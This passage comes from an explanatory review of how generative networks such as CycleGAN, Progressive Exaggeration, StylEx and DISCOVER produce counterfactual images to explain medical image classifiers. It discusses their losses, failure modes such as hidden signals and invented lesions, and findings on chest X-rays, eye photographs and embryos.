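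Baumgartner and colleagues then used 5,778 brain scans of 1,288 people with Alzheimer's disease or with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes it. They trained on the scans of 825 of these people and kept the rest for validation and testing. For the 50 people in the test set who had developed Alzheimer's between scans, they subtracted the earlier scan from the later one and compared the result with the map. The correlation averaged 0.27, against 0.13 for the best heatmap. A correlation of 0.27 is low, but the subtracted scans also reflect ageing and alignment errors. The maps showed shrinkage in the hippocampus and around the fluid-filled ventricles, as expected for the disease.

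Two other studies used label-trained CycleGANs to investigate particular classifiers. In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that detect diabetic macular oedema in retinal photographs, possibly from signs that doctors had not recognised. They translated photographs between the two classes and treated the visible changes, such as changes in hard exudates, as hypotheses. They then tested candidate cues separately, which suits a label-trained network because it is good at suggesting cues but can't confirm them.

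*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined classifiers trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, as many groups did early in the pandemic. The classifiers did well on images from the same sources and much worse on images from new hospitals. When a CycleGAN translated X-rays between the classes, it altered the lungs but also the letters that radiographers place on the film to mark left and right.

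The translated images alone show only that the two collections used different markers. To test whether a classifier relied on them, DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between real X-rays and measured the effect on the classifier's output. Because the swap changes the markers but not the patient's lungs, any change in output is evidence that the classifier relies on the markers, which the CycleGAN's images could not provide.

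### Bringing in the classifier

A simple way to involve the classifier is to sort the training images by its scores instead of by their labels. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) did this to train a CycleGAN for comparison with its own method. For each of three chest X-ray findings, the training set contained 2,000 images that the classifier scored above 0.9 and 2,000 that it scored below 0.1.

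Sorting by score only partly solves the problem, because the two sets differ both in what the classifier responds to and in everything that tends to accompany it. If the classifier responds only to heart width, and people with wide hearts tend to have pacemakers, the high-scoring set will still contain more pacemakers.

The stronger option is to run the classifier on the redrawn image during training and penalise the generator when the score is wrong. *ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) was an early example. Its network produces a changed image and a mask that limits where the change applies, and it is trained so that the classifier assigns the blended result to the other class. *GANterfactual*, from 2022, keeps all of CycleGAN and adds a loss term that penalises a translated image if the classifier doesn't assign it to the intended class. It was developed because heatmaps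 are especially unhelpful for explaining texture.

The most thoroughly tested method of this kind is Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, developed on faces and chest X-rays. It replaces the two sets with a scale. A user asks for a particular classifier score $c$ between 0 and 1, and the network redraws the image to match:

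$$x_c = G(E(x), c).$$

Requesting scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on produces a series of images in which, for example, a heart gradually grows. Like the methods in earlier sections, the network has an encoder and a generator, but it needs no search because the requested score goes directly into the generator's layers.

### The losses in Progressive Exaggeration

The encoder $E$, generator $G$ and discriminator $D$ train together on three losses:

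$$\min_{E,G}\max_D\; \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{rec}.$$

The adversarial loss makes the pictures realistic. The classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = r(c \mid x) + D_{KL}\left[f(x_c)\,\|\,c\right].$$

The second part directly penalises any difference between the classifier's score for the redrawn image and the requested score. The 2019 version uses a requested change in score instead of a target score, but works the same way.

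The first part, $r(c \mid x)$, belongs to the discriminator and checks whether an image looks like real images with that score. The program divides the range of scores into ten bins. To prevent the discriminator from treating these as ten unrelated classes, the score for bin $n$ is a running sum,

$$r(c = n \mid x) = \sum_{i<n} v_i^\top \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the discriminator's description of the image and each $v_i$ is a learned vector. Bins 3 and 8 differ by the five terms from $v_3$ to $v_7$, while neighbouring bins differ by only one. This encourages smooth changes along the scale.

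The divergence part rewards changes that affect the classifier's output. The discriminator part rewards any change that makes the picture resemble real images in the requested bin, including adding features that correlate with a high score without affecting it. So even a network trained on the classifier's scores can draw a pacemaker that doesn't affect them.

The reconstruction loss compares the original with two copies:

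$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = d\left(x,\; G(E(x), f(x))\right) + d\left(x,\; G(E(x_c), f(x))\right).$$

The generator produces the first copy using the image's current score as the target, so the image should not change. It produces the second by changing the score to $c$ and then back to the original, as in CycleGAN.

To see how much the classifier loss contributes, Singla and colleagues removed the divergence term and retrained the network. They also compared their method with CycleGAN and with a variational-autoencoder version of xGEM, the latent search by Joshi and colleagues. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that reversed the classifier's output.

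| Method | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Edema (fluid in the lungs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same without the divergence term | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| CycleGAN on images sorted by score | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| xGEM | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

Without the divergence term, Progressive Exaggeration did no better than CycleGAN, even though its discriminator still used the classifier's scores. Evidently, the generator has to learn from the classifier's response to the images it produces, not just from images sorted or binned by score.

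By the paper's formula, a counterfactual succeeds only if the score changes by more than 0.8, so an image that went from 0.1 to 0.7 would count as a failure. This strict criterion doesn't fully account for CycleGAN's poor results, though. When it translated low-scoring X-rays to raise their scores, the new images scored below 0.5 on average.

CycleGAN produced the most realistic images, as measured by Fréchet inception distance (lower is better). Progressive Exaggeration's scores were 1.3 to 4.3 times as high as CycleGAN's, and xGEM's were 3.5 to 12.5 times as high. Some of CycleGAN's advantage comes from X-rays it barely changed, which look realistic but explain little about the classifier. Radiology residents who compared the explanations remarked that some of CycleGAN's images were almost identical to the original.

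### Keeping the patient in the picture

The 2019 network was much better at preserving faces than chests. Singla and colleagues used the encoder to find the generated image closest to each original, then checked how often it was that original's own counterfactual. The figure was 88% for smiles and 28% for cardiomegaly. The generated X-rays kept the general shape of the lungs but lost details such as the breasts and collar bones.

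The 2021 version replaces the ordinary pixel difference with a loss that uses two additional networks:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\sum S_j(x)\,|x - x'|}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{KL}\left[O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\right].$$

$S_j$ marks the pixels in region $j$, which may be the heart, the lungs or the background. The inner sums run over pixels, so the loss averages the error within each region and then adds these averages. Suppose a heart covers 6,000 of the 65,536 pixels in an X-ray, and the copy is wrong by 0.2 at each of them but perfect elsewhere. The average error is 0.018 over the whole picture but 0.2 within the heart. The second term penalises a copy in which pacemakers and other hardware become harder for a detector $O$ to find.

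With this loss, a detector still found a pacemaker in 52% of the counterfactuals of X-rays that had one, up from 40% with the plain pixel difference. For other hardware, the figure rose from 32% to 63%. The detector was only about 80% accurate, so these figures are rough, but many devices clearly still disappeared.

A missing pacemaker makes it harder to tell why the score changed. Singla and colleagues therefore took 300 X-rays of people with a pacemaker and a positive prediction for cardiomegaly, painted over the device, and ran the classifier again. The score changed by only 0.03 on average. This test is simple, needed no generator, and is convincing, at least for the average patient.

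Protecting devices can hide shortcuts that the classifier uses. The section on Latent Shift described a radiologist's suspicion that chest tubes were triggering predictions of pneumothorax. An explainer that had learned to preserve tubes would tend to hide that shortcut. The loss discourages the removal of a device but doesn't forbid it, because it applies only to the reconstructed copies and not to the counterfactual. Still, anyone looking for shortcuts should be wary of deciding in advance which parts of the image ought to stay the same.

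### Measuring the change

Singla and colleagues also measured whether the images changed in medically sensible ways. For cardiomegaly, they used the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, which doctors usually consider abnormal above 0.5. For pleural effusion, they trained a detector to score how healthy the costophrenic recess looks. The recess is the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, and it becomes blunt when fluid collects there.

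They started with real X-rays that the classifier scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, and asked for the opposite extreme.

| Measurement | Low-scoring X-rays | After raising the score | High-scoring X-rays | After lowering the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart width / chest width | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Healthy appearance of the recess | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All four changes go in the expected direction and are far too large to be due to chance. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant features.

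The heart's width, however, changed much more when the score was lowered than when it was raised. Lowering the score shrank the heart by 0.14 of the chest's width, to well below the average for real low-scoring X-rays. Raising the score widened it by only about 0.03, which left it at the edge of normal and well short of the 0.56 found in real high-scoring X-rays. Yet the classifier scored most of these widened hearts as clear cases of cardiomegaly, so something other than heart width probably contributed to the score. It might be the heart's shape, the density of the image, or a pattern too faint to see. Several of the residents noticed changes in density that they considered irrelevant to the diagnosis.

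Even a perfectly symmetrical result would leave some doubt about what the classifier uses, because the discriminator's part of the loss would encourage wider hearts in high-scoring pictures whatever features the classifier relied on. The measurements are better evidence that the pictures are medically plausible than that the classifier relies on the features a doctor would use.

An experiment in the 2019 paper comes closer to testing the explanation itself. Singla and colleagues deliberately trained one smile classifier on photographs in which everyone smiling was a man, so that it could use gender as a shortcut, and trained another on balanced photographs. They generated counterfactuals for both and used a separate network to classify gender. When the explainer removed a smile, the apparent gender changed in 35% of images for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added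 a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%.

The planted bias is easy to see when the explainer removes a smile but nearly invisible when it adds one, so an auditor who generated only smiling faces could easily have missed it. The comparison also depends on both explainers being trained on similar photographs, because a generator can learn a link between gender and smiling from its own training data.

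### Allowing only changes of shape

A redrawn brain scan can be hard to interpret even when the right region changes. A darker patch might mean that the tissue has shrunk, its composition has changed, or its boundary has moved. In *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by letting the generator warp the image but not change the brightness of the tissue.

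Arudkar and colleagues base their method on StarGAN, which Choi, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2018. StarGAN uses a single generator that receives the image and the label of the target class, whereas CycleGAN needs a pair of generators for every pair of classes. In the original StarGAN, the discriminator also learns to classify images, and the generator learns from these classifications what each class looks like. Arudkar and colleagues replace them with the classifications of the classifier they want to explain.

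The generator outputs a displacement $\phi(p)$ for every point $p$ in the scan, and the program builds the counterfactual by moving existing brightness values around:

$$x'(p) = x(p + \phi(p)).$$

The generator builds $\phi$ so that the deformation is smooth and reversible, without tearing or folding the brain. Besides the classifier and adversarial losses, training penalises sharp bends, large displacements and changes to the blurred image, but it uses no cycle loss.

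They tested the method on a classifier for Parkinson's disease that was 78% accurate. Deformation alone changed the classifier's prediction on every test scan, both from healthy to Parkinson's and the reverse. They then divided the brain into five regions and deformed one at a time. Deforming only the region that contains the midbrain changed the prediction for 93% of the scans classified as healthy and 99% of those classified as Parkinson's. Deforming only the other four regions almost always changed the prediction too. So deforming the midbrain region was sufficient but not necessary, and the classifier could reach the same answer from several parts of the brain.

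A second classifier provides a better check on the explanations because the correct explanation was known. Arudkar and colleagues made an artificial disease by deforming healthy scans, either shrinking white matter in the cerebellum or distorting the right ventricle. The classifier detected this disease with 99.8% accuracy. The average deformation showed both features when the generator made diseased scans look healthy, but only one when it made healthy scans look diseased.

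The missing feature makes sense because one sign is enough to make a brain look diseased, and training that rewards a generator only for reaching the target class doesn't push it to learn a second. Making a diseased brain look healthy, however, requires removing whichever sign is present. A user who looked only at the healthy-to-diseased images would have missed half of what the classifier had learned. The same problem applies to Progressive Exaggeration and may partly explain why its two directions gave such different results.

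The Parkinson's results need more caution. Arudkar and colleagues write that the method found shrinkage of the brainstem, a known feature of the disease. But in their measurements, both the brainstem and the ventricles expanded when a healthy scan became a Parkinson's one. The sign of these changes might be a matter of convention, because $\phi$ records where each brightness value comes from, not where it goes. Reversing the sign would make both the brainstem and the ventricles shrink, but the loss of brain tissue normally enlarges the ventricles.

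The training data also make a shortcut possible. All the patients with Parkinson's came from one study, while about five in six of the healthy people in the training set came from two others. A classifier could do fairly well by recognising differences between the studies' scans, such as contrast. A generator that can only deform the image can't reproduce a difference in contrast, so it would find some deformation that changed the prediction instead, and that deformation would look like an anatomical difference.

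Arudkar and colleagues trained a second generator that could change brightness freely. It altered mostly the same regions, which is somewhat reassuring. It changed the prediction for at least 98.5% of the Parkinson's test scans while altering the average brightness by less than a thousandth of the full range, about a fifteenth as much as the bending did. Changes that small may be concentrated in a few important places, or they may be close to adversarial.

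### Hidden signals

The cycle loss can cause a generator to hide details of its input in its output, which matters for explanations. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The reconstructed photographs contained details, such as small dark features on a roof, that were not visible on the map. The first generator had encoded them in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern, and the second had learned to decode it.

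Translating between diseased and healthy images is an ideal setting for this trick. To turn a diseased retina into a healthy one, the generator has to remove the lesions. The cycle loss then requires the other generator to put them back in the same places. The healthy image can't visibly show where the lesions were, so the first generator can fully satisfy both losses only by hiding their positions in the image.

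When the goal is to explain a classifier, a hidden pattern undermines the comparison between the two images, because the classifier receives the pattern along with the visible change. If the score drops after the lesions disappear, the cause could be the missing lesions or the hidden pattern that encodes them. Chu and colleagues linked the effect to adversarial examples. Progressive Exaggeration also has a cycle loss. Its network receives the original score when it reconstructs the original image, but not the position of a pacemaker or a lesion, so the loss also rewards hiding that information in the translated image.

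One countermeasure is to add noise to the translated image before translating it back, which masks a faint signal but leaves a visible change intact. Blurring provides a similar test after training. If slightly blurring the counterfactual restores the classifier's original score, this suggests that the visible change was not responsible for the new score, although blurring can also remove fine detail that the classifier really uses.

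A more thorough approach is to drop the cycle loss. Baumgartner et al. and Arudkar et al. keep the patient recognisable by penalising large changes directly, so their generators don't have to make images from which the original can be reconstructed. Training therefore no longer rewards hiding information about the original, but a generator trained on a classifier's response can still learn faint patterns that fool it.

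### Invented lesions

The adversarial loss causes a different problem. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) used GANs to convert one type of brain scan into another, which should have left the anatomy unchanged. They varied the proportion of scans with tumours in the target set and found that tumours became more common in the output as that proportion rose. The networks removed real tumours when the target set contained only healthy brains, and added tumours to healthy brains when it contained mostly scans with tumours.

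The networks' behaviour followed from their losses. A discriminator compares sets of images, so if tumours are common in one set and rare in the other, it can use a missing tumour to identify a generated image. Cohen and colleagues warned against using such images for diagnosis.

An explainer is unusual in that it is supposed to add and remove lesions, and its two image sets differ in disease rate by design. Other differences between the sets are dangerous because the network will reproduce them too. If the diseased patients are older, it will age the healthy ones, and if they more often had portable X-rays, it will change the exposure. To a viewer, these changes look just like the cues they were hoping to find.

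Balancing the training sets helps with differences that researchers recorded. For example, Arudkar and colleagues matched their training participants for age and sex, but not for the study in which they were scanned. Penalising large changes also helps, because it discourages unnecessary additions. A classifier loss ensures that the generated image contains something the classifier responds to, but it doesn't remove the other changes.

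GANs can also invent features that were in neither set of images. Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* that GANs sometimes leave circular blobs in an image, which could be mistaken for clots or tumours. This was one of the reasons they switched to a diffusion model.

### Redrawing compared with searching

Once trained, a translation GAN explains a new image quickly, in one pass, whereas xGEM has to run an optimisation for each image and StylEx has to measure the effects of many separate edits. But Singla and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three findings, using 25,000 to 30,000 X-rays per network, and a new classifier would need new networks.

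Some translation GANs also avoid the reconstruction gap. Baumgartner's network adds a map to the original scan, and Arudkar's warps the scan, so a map of zeros or a displacement of zero returns the original exactly. Every difference between the two images, and every change in score, therefore comes from the edit. Progressive Exaggeration still has the gap because it encodes each X-ray as 1,024 numbers and redraws it from them, which can erase thin wires.

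An additive map can contain any pattern of pixels, including patterns that no compact decoder could produce. Latent Shift relies on its decoder to filter out adversarial noise, while a network that edits the original image relies on the discriminator to detect it. Baumgartner and colleagues tried optimising an additive map against a classifier without a discriminator, using only penalties for size and roughness. On the artificial squares, the map's correlation with the ground truth was 0.06, against 0.94 for the full method. The two methods also differ in that the first uses a classifier and the second learns from the labels, but the penalties for size and roughness were clearly not enough to give a complete map.

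The main drawback is that all the cues change together, whereas StylEx tries to offer them as separate edits. The gradual series in Progressive Exaggeration doesn't separate them, because heart size and exposure can change together throughout. *DISSECT* (2021) makes the related criticism that the method finds only one way to change the classifier's output. Separating the cues requires another experiment, such as swapping the markers on real X-rays or painting over a pacemaker, and the experimenter must be able to edit each cue alone.

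## What did StylEx find in eye photographs and chest X-rays?

Lang and colleagues chose StylEx over a CycleGAN because they worried that the most striking change in a picture would hide the others. Their study, published in *eBioMedicine* in April 2024, is the largest medical use of the method. It covered eight classifiers and three kinds of image, and a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists tried to work out what each edit showed.

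### Eight classifiers

Doctors can already do some of the eight tasks, such as spotting a cataract in a photograph of the eye. The researchers used these as positive controls, since they knew roughly what StylEx ought to find. Others are tasks that doctors can't do, such as telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

The photographs of the front of the eye came from a Los Angeles screening programme for people with diabetes, and the retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. The abnormality classifier was trained on X-rays from five hospital centres in India and a public American collection. The race classifier was trained on X-rays from one Boston hospital, labelled with the race patients gave on admission. The last two columns below show how many attributes passed an automatic filter and how many the panel discussed in detail.

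| Image | Prediction | AUC | Passed filter | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of eye | High blood sugar (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of eye | Low haemoglobin (under 11 g/dL) | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
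| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues say they chose classifiers with an AUC above about 0.8, so that each had learned something worth showing. Four of the eight fall below 0.8, with AUCs of 0.79, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.70. The first two might be close enough, but the other two hardly are. StylEx can still show what a weak classifier responds to, which may be all a developer wants to know. But a weak classifier is a poor source of new ideas about disease, because much of what it responds to may be noise.

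Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. Once the program had found an attribute for the main task, it measured how the same edit changed these other predictions. This helps to detect confounders, which are factors that affect both the image and the label. The abnormality classifier did not make these extra predictions. A drawback of the check is that training a network to predict sex may cause it to learn features that it then uses to predict haemoglobin.

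### The revised selection rule

The generators produced images of 512 by 512 pixels, and training took eight days on four TPUv3 chips, which are Google's own processors. To choose attributes, Lang and colleagues replaced the AttFind search with a simpler filter:

1. Start with 5,952 StyleSpace coordinates and discard the first 2,048, which control the generator's earliest layers. Their edits were coarse and often unrealistic, though this also removes any real large-scale cues among them.
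2. Move each of the other 3,904 up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, 500 from each class.
3. For each class, find the percentage $P$ of images whose predicted probability changes by more than 0.15.
4. Keep the coordinate if $P$ is above $X$ for both classes, or above $2X$ for at least one.
5. Discard it if its effects are inconsistent. If raising the coordinate favours one class, lowering it must favour the other.

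The second step alone takes 7.8 million edited images. The researchers usually set $X$ to about 10%, but they adjusted it by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes. They ended up with three to nine per classifier, 42 in all. A different $X$ would have given a different list, so the counts in the table don't show which classifiers used more cues.

A step of four standard deviations is large. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, only about one in 16,000 lies that far from the average, so many of the edits must have pushed the coordinate well beyond its usual range. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large steps can make images look unrealistic. An attribute that passes the filter can change the classifier's output when exaggerated, but it may matter much less for ordinary patients.

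The filter also measures probabilities, whereas AttFind measured logits, so it favours attributes that affect images the classifier was already unsure about.

AttFind excludes images that an earlier attribute has already explained, but the filter doesn't. Two coordinates that make nearly the same change to an image can therefore both pass, so a person had to remove the duplicates.

### How the panel worked

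The panel for chest X-rays included a radiologist with 18 years of experience, and the panel for eye images included two ophthalmologists. Both panels also included two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a human-computer interaction specialist, and a scientist with experience in several types of medical imaging. For each attribute, the panelists watched five animated images and saw how the classifier's prediction changed. The clinicians first described what they saw, then the social scientists added their notes, and everyone searched the literature before the panel met.

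People with different backgrounds noticed different things about the same attribute. For one attribute of the haemoglobin classifier, the engineers wrote only "eye makeup". An ophthalmologist pointed out that women wear more makeup and tend to have lower haemoglobin, so the makeup was probably a proxy for sex. Others noticed that the edit changed only black eyeliner, and wondered whether it would have the same effect on darker skin or with other colours.

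### Signs doctors already knew

For cataracts, StylEx found the whitish spokes that, in one common type of cataract, grow from the edge of the lens towards its centre. It also found a dimmer red reflex, the orange-red glow of light returning from the retina. A cloudy lens blocks this light. For abnormal chest X-rays, StylEx found an enlarged left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and a widening of the area around the aorta, which is common in older people with hardened arteries.

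The panel considered more ordinary explanations for both X-ray attributes. A heart changes size as it beats, but the edit for one attribute enlarged only part of the heart. Portable X-rays can make the centre of the chest look wider, but they should make the heart look wider too, and the edit for the other attribute did not change the heart.

Other attributes matched signs that accompany a condition without defining it. Narrower retinal arteries raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure, wider retinal veins raised that of smoking, and less prominent vessels on the white of the eye raised that of low haemoglobin. The blood pressure and smoking results are encouraging because StylEx found signs that other researchers had reported, even though both classifiers were below the stated AUC threshold. It is hard to name the cause of the wider veins, because heart disease widens them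 too and the panel doubted that anyone could find a group of smokers free of such complications.

### Eyeliner and an unexpected ring

Making the eyeliner thicker and denser raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which fits the ophthalmologist's explanation. Lang and colleagues conclude that developers would need to address this confounder before considering using such a model.

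Another attribute was the width of the corneal arcus, a pale ring that often develops around the edge of the cornea in older people. Widening this ring raised the predicted probability that the patient was over 60, as expected, but lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The second result is surprising because HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, tends to rise with age.

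The likely explanation is the Los Angeles programme's practice of referring patients with serious eye disease elsewhere. These patients tended to have high blood sugar, so the older people who remained were healthier than usual. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested this explanation, which an ophthalmologist would have been unlikely to work out from the pictures alone. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported it.

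### Exposure

The third attribute of the abnormality classifier was the darkness of the whole X-ray. Exposure is a good test of these methods because it has no location. Darkening every pixel by $\delta$ changes the classifier's logit by roughly

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\delta \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, this sum has 262,144 terms. Suppose the gradient is −0.0001 logits per grey level at 100 pixels on the edge of the heart and −0.000001 at every other pixel. Darkening the whole image by ten grey levels raises the logit by 2.6 through the other pixels and by only 0.1 through the heart's edge. But a gradient heatmap would mark the heart's edge a hundred times more strongly than the rest of the image, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier was relying on the heart.

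The search found this attribute even though it apparently left out the coordinates most likely to control it. A standard StyleGAN2 for images of this size has exactly 5,952 coordinates for its internal feature maps, and more for converting those maps to colour. In the face generator that Wu and colleagues studied, the colour coordinates were the ones that changed the whole picture.

The panel suspected that portable X-rays explained why darkening raised the model's score, so Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for portable and standard X-rays. If darkening still raised the score of a model trained only on standard X-rays, portable machines could not be the whole explanation.

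The mixture of training data could also be responsible. The American collection was selected to include many abnormal X-rays. If its images were darker than the Indian ones, a classifier could use darkness to predict which collection an image came from. Comparing the exposure of the two collections would test this.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The results section reports that darker, over-exposed images scored as more abnormal, but the abstract refers to "underexposure" and the discussion to "low exposure". More radiation makes a normally displayed X-ray darker, so the results section is at least internally consistent, and the other two terms are probably mistakes. Both remain in the published version, and a reader who relied on the abstract would look for the problem in pale images instead of dark ones.

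### Collar bones and race

The race classifier had an AUC of 0.96, although doctors don't know how to tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. One attribute changed the height of the collar bones relative to the tops of the lungs, and when they were higher, the predicted probability that the patient was Black went down.

The panel suspected that the classifier was detecting the type of X-ray. In a portable X-ray, the patient usually lies down and the beam passes from front to back, which makes the collar bones appear higher. In a standard X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected them to have more front-to-back X-rays. High collar bones would then have been evidence for Black race, but for the classifier they were evidence against it.

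In this dataset, however, 69% of Black patients' X-rays were front-to-back, compared with 76% of White patients'. The direction of the attribute therefore fits the data, as Lang and colleagues point out in Google's summary of the study.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. Across all the patients who weren't Black, about 75% of X-rays were front-to-back. A classifier that knew only the type of X-ray would have an AUC of just 0.53. Going from a front-to-back X-ray to a standard one changes the log-odds that the patient is Black by

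$$\ln\frac{0.311}{0.249} - \ln\frac{0.689}{0.751} \approx 0.31,$$

which can move a probability by at most 0.08. The attribute passed a filter that required changes of more than 0.15 in a substantial share of images. Either the classifier gave the type of X-ray more weight than it deserved on its own, or the exaggerated edit changed something else, or collar-bone position carries other information. One possibility the panel raised was a curved upper spine, which makes the collar bones appear lower. It is more common in people with low bone density, but that would predict the opposite result.

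The panel also discussed more prominent bones, which raised this classifier's predicted probability of Black race, and larger upper lungs, which lowered it. Denser bones look more prominent, and studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel refused to treat this as evidence of a biological difference, because race is a social category and diet and surroundings also affect bone. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic lung disease. Some studies find this disease less often in Black patients, but doctors may also screen them for it less.

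### Two open hypotheses

Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The margins contain the meibomian glands, which supply the oil in tears, and disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes. The panel thought the paleness might be a subtle sign of gland disease.

The idea is worth investigating, but the evidence for it is weak. The classifier had the lowest AUC of the eight, at 0.70. Everyone in the dataset already had diabetes, so the attribute could at most distinguish well-controlled cases from poorly controlled ones. The panel also listed medication, irritants, hygiene and makeup as possible causes. Makeup is a serious possibility, since another classifier trained on the same photographs responded to eyeliner.

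The sex classifier is a better starting point, with an AUC of 0.94. When StylEx made the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, easier to see, the classifier gave a higher probability that the patient was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Short-sightedness and the amount of pigment at the back of the eye both affect how visible these vessels are, so the cause may be a difference in one or both between the particular men and women in UK Biobank. The next step would be to measure both in the same volunteers.

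Lang and colleagues say that their method "was not designed to assess causality". They present the attributes as hypotheses and leave most of the testing to later studies.

### From 42 attributes to 15

According to the supplement, the panel didn't have time to discuss all the attributes, although the methods section says it did. One expert for each kind of image chose 15 of the 42 attributes beforehand, judging whether each change was clear, distinct from the others, and physiologically plausible.

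The last criterion is a problem when the aim is to find shortcuts. An auditor would need to know if a classifier used the letters on an X-ray film or a scratch on a lens, but the resulting attribute would make no physiological sense. The experts did not apply the criterion strictly, since they accepted exposure and eyeliner. But the 15 attributes are probably more medical, on the whole, than the 42, and the proportion of known signs among them is a poor measure of how often the classifiers used sound evidence.

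The panel's job was also harder when a change had no obvious name. Lang and colleagues mention attributes that experts could see clearly in the animations but could not describe or explain. The supplement lists every attribute that passed the filter, with an expert's description, so other researchers can look through the ones the panel skipped.

### Embryos

Oded Rotem, Assaf Zaritsky and their collaborators published DISCOVER in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It also produces separate edits, but uses a different generator. They mainly apply it to a classifier that judges the quality of embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

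*DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024) describes an autoencoder trained with six losses. Two make the reconstructions realistic and accurate, and a third penalises the reconstruction gap, as StylEx's classifier loss does. The other three reduce correlations among the numbers in the code and tie some of them to the classifier's score. The program then ranks these numbers by their correlation with the score and changes them one at a time.

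Uncorrelated numbers don't guarantee separate edits. Suppose two cues $a$ and $b$, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of $\rho$ in the training images. An autoencoder could represent them with two uncorrelated numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$a = u_1, \qquad b = \rho\,u_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u_2.$$

Raising $u_1$ by 3 raises $a$ by 3 and $b$ by $3\rho$. The codes can be uncorrelated even though the features are correlated, because $u_1$ changes both features in the picture. For example, if large embryos also tend to have better outer cells, with a correlation of 0.6, an edit that enlarges the embryo by three standard deviations will also improve the outer cells by 1.8 standard deviations.

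Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) report the embryo results in a conference abstract. They collected 11,211 time-lapse videos from three IVF centres and trained a classifier to separate high-quality from low-quality blastocysts, which are embryos about five days old. Embryologists' assessments of the edited images linked the two highest-ranked features to the size of the blastocyst and the quality of its outer cell layer, both standard grading criteria. An embryologist interpreted the third as the appearance of the fluid-filled cavity, which looked denser and more granular in embryos that the classifier rated highly. The usual criteria cover how far the cavity has expanded but not its texture, so texture could be a new sign of quality or a quirk of the classifier.

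DISCOVER did not find the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that becomes the fetus, although embryologists had used it to label the training data. Rotem and colleagues suggest that several other features together may have carried the same information. The classifier might also not have used it, or the autoencoder might have reproduced it too poorly for any edit to change it. Embryologists can't tell which explanation is right from the expert check, because they can only assess the features they are shown.

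Rotem and Zaritsky also tried the method on small greyscale pictures of animals and people. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top three features changed nose size, the muzzle and face size. StylEx had found ears, pupils and mouths for its own cat-and-dog classifier. The two lists are compatible because they describe different classifiers.

### Later versions of StylEx

Before Google's medical study, *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted the StyleGAN approach to chest X-rays, using a search algorithm called EigenFind that needs less computing. More recent work has focused on the generator.

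Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProjectedEx*, modified StylEx for magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of prostate cancer because they thought the original could not draw the scans' subtle features well enough. Their version keeps the appended logits and the four-part loss but compares images at four scales, from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8. Each input was a 64-by-64-pixel crop centred on a hand-marked lesion, with three types of scan in place of the three colour channels. The classifiers had to separate low-risk from high-risk cancers.

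ProjectedEx produced more realistic images than a rebuilt StylEx for all four classifiers tested. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell from 127 to 109 with EfficientNet, the most accurate classifier, from 178 to 118 with MobileNet, and only from 149 to 145 with ShuffleNet. FID measures only realism, so the improvement doesn't show that the attributes explain the classifiers any better. The tight crops also prevent the generator from showing any cue outside the lesion's immediate surroundings, though the classifiers couldn't use such a cue either.

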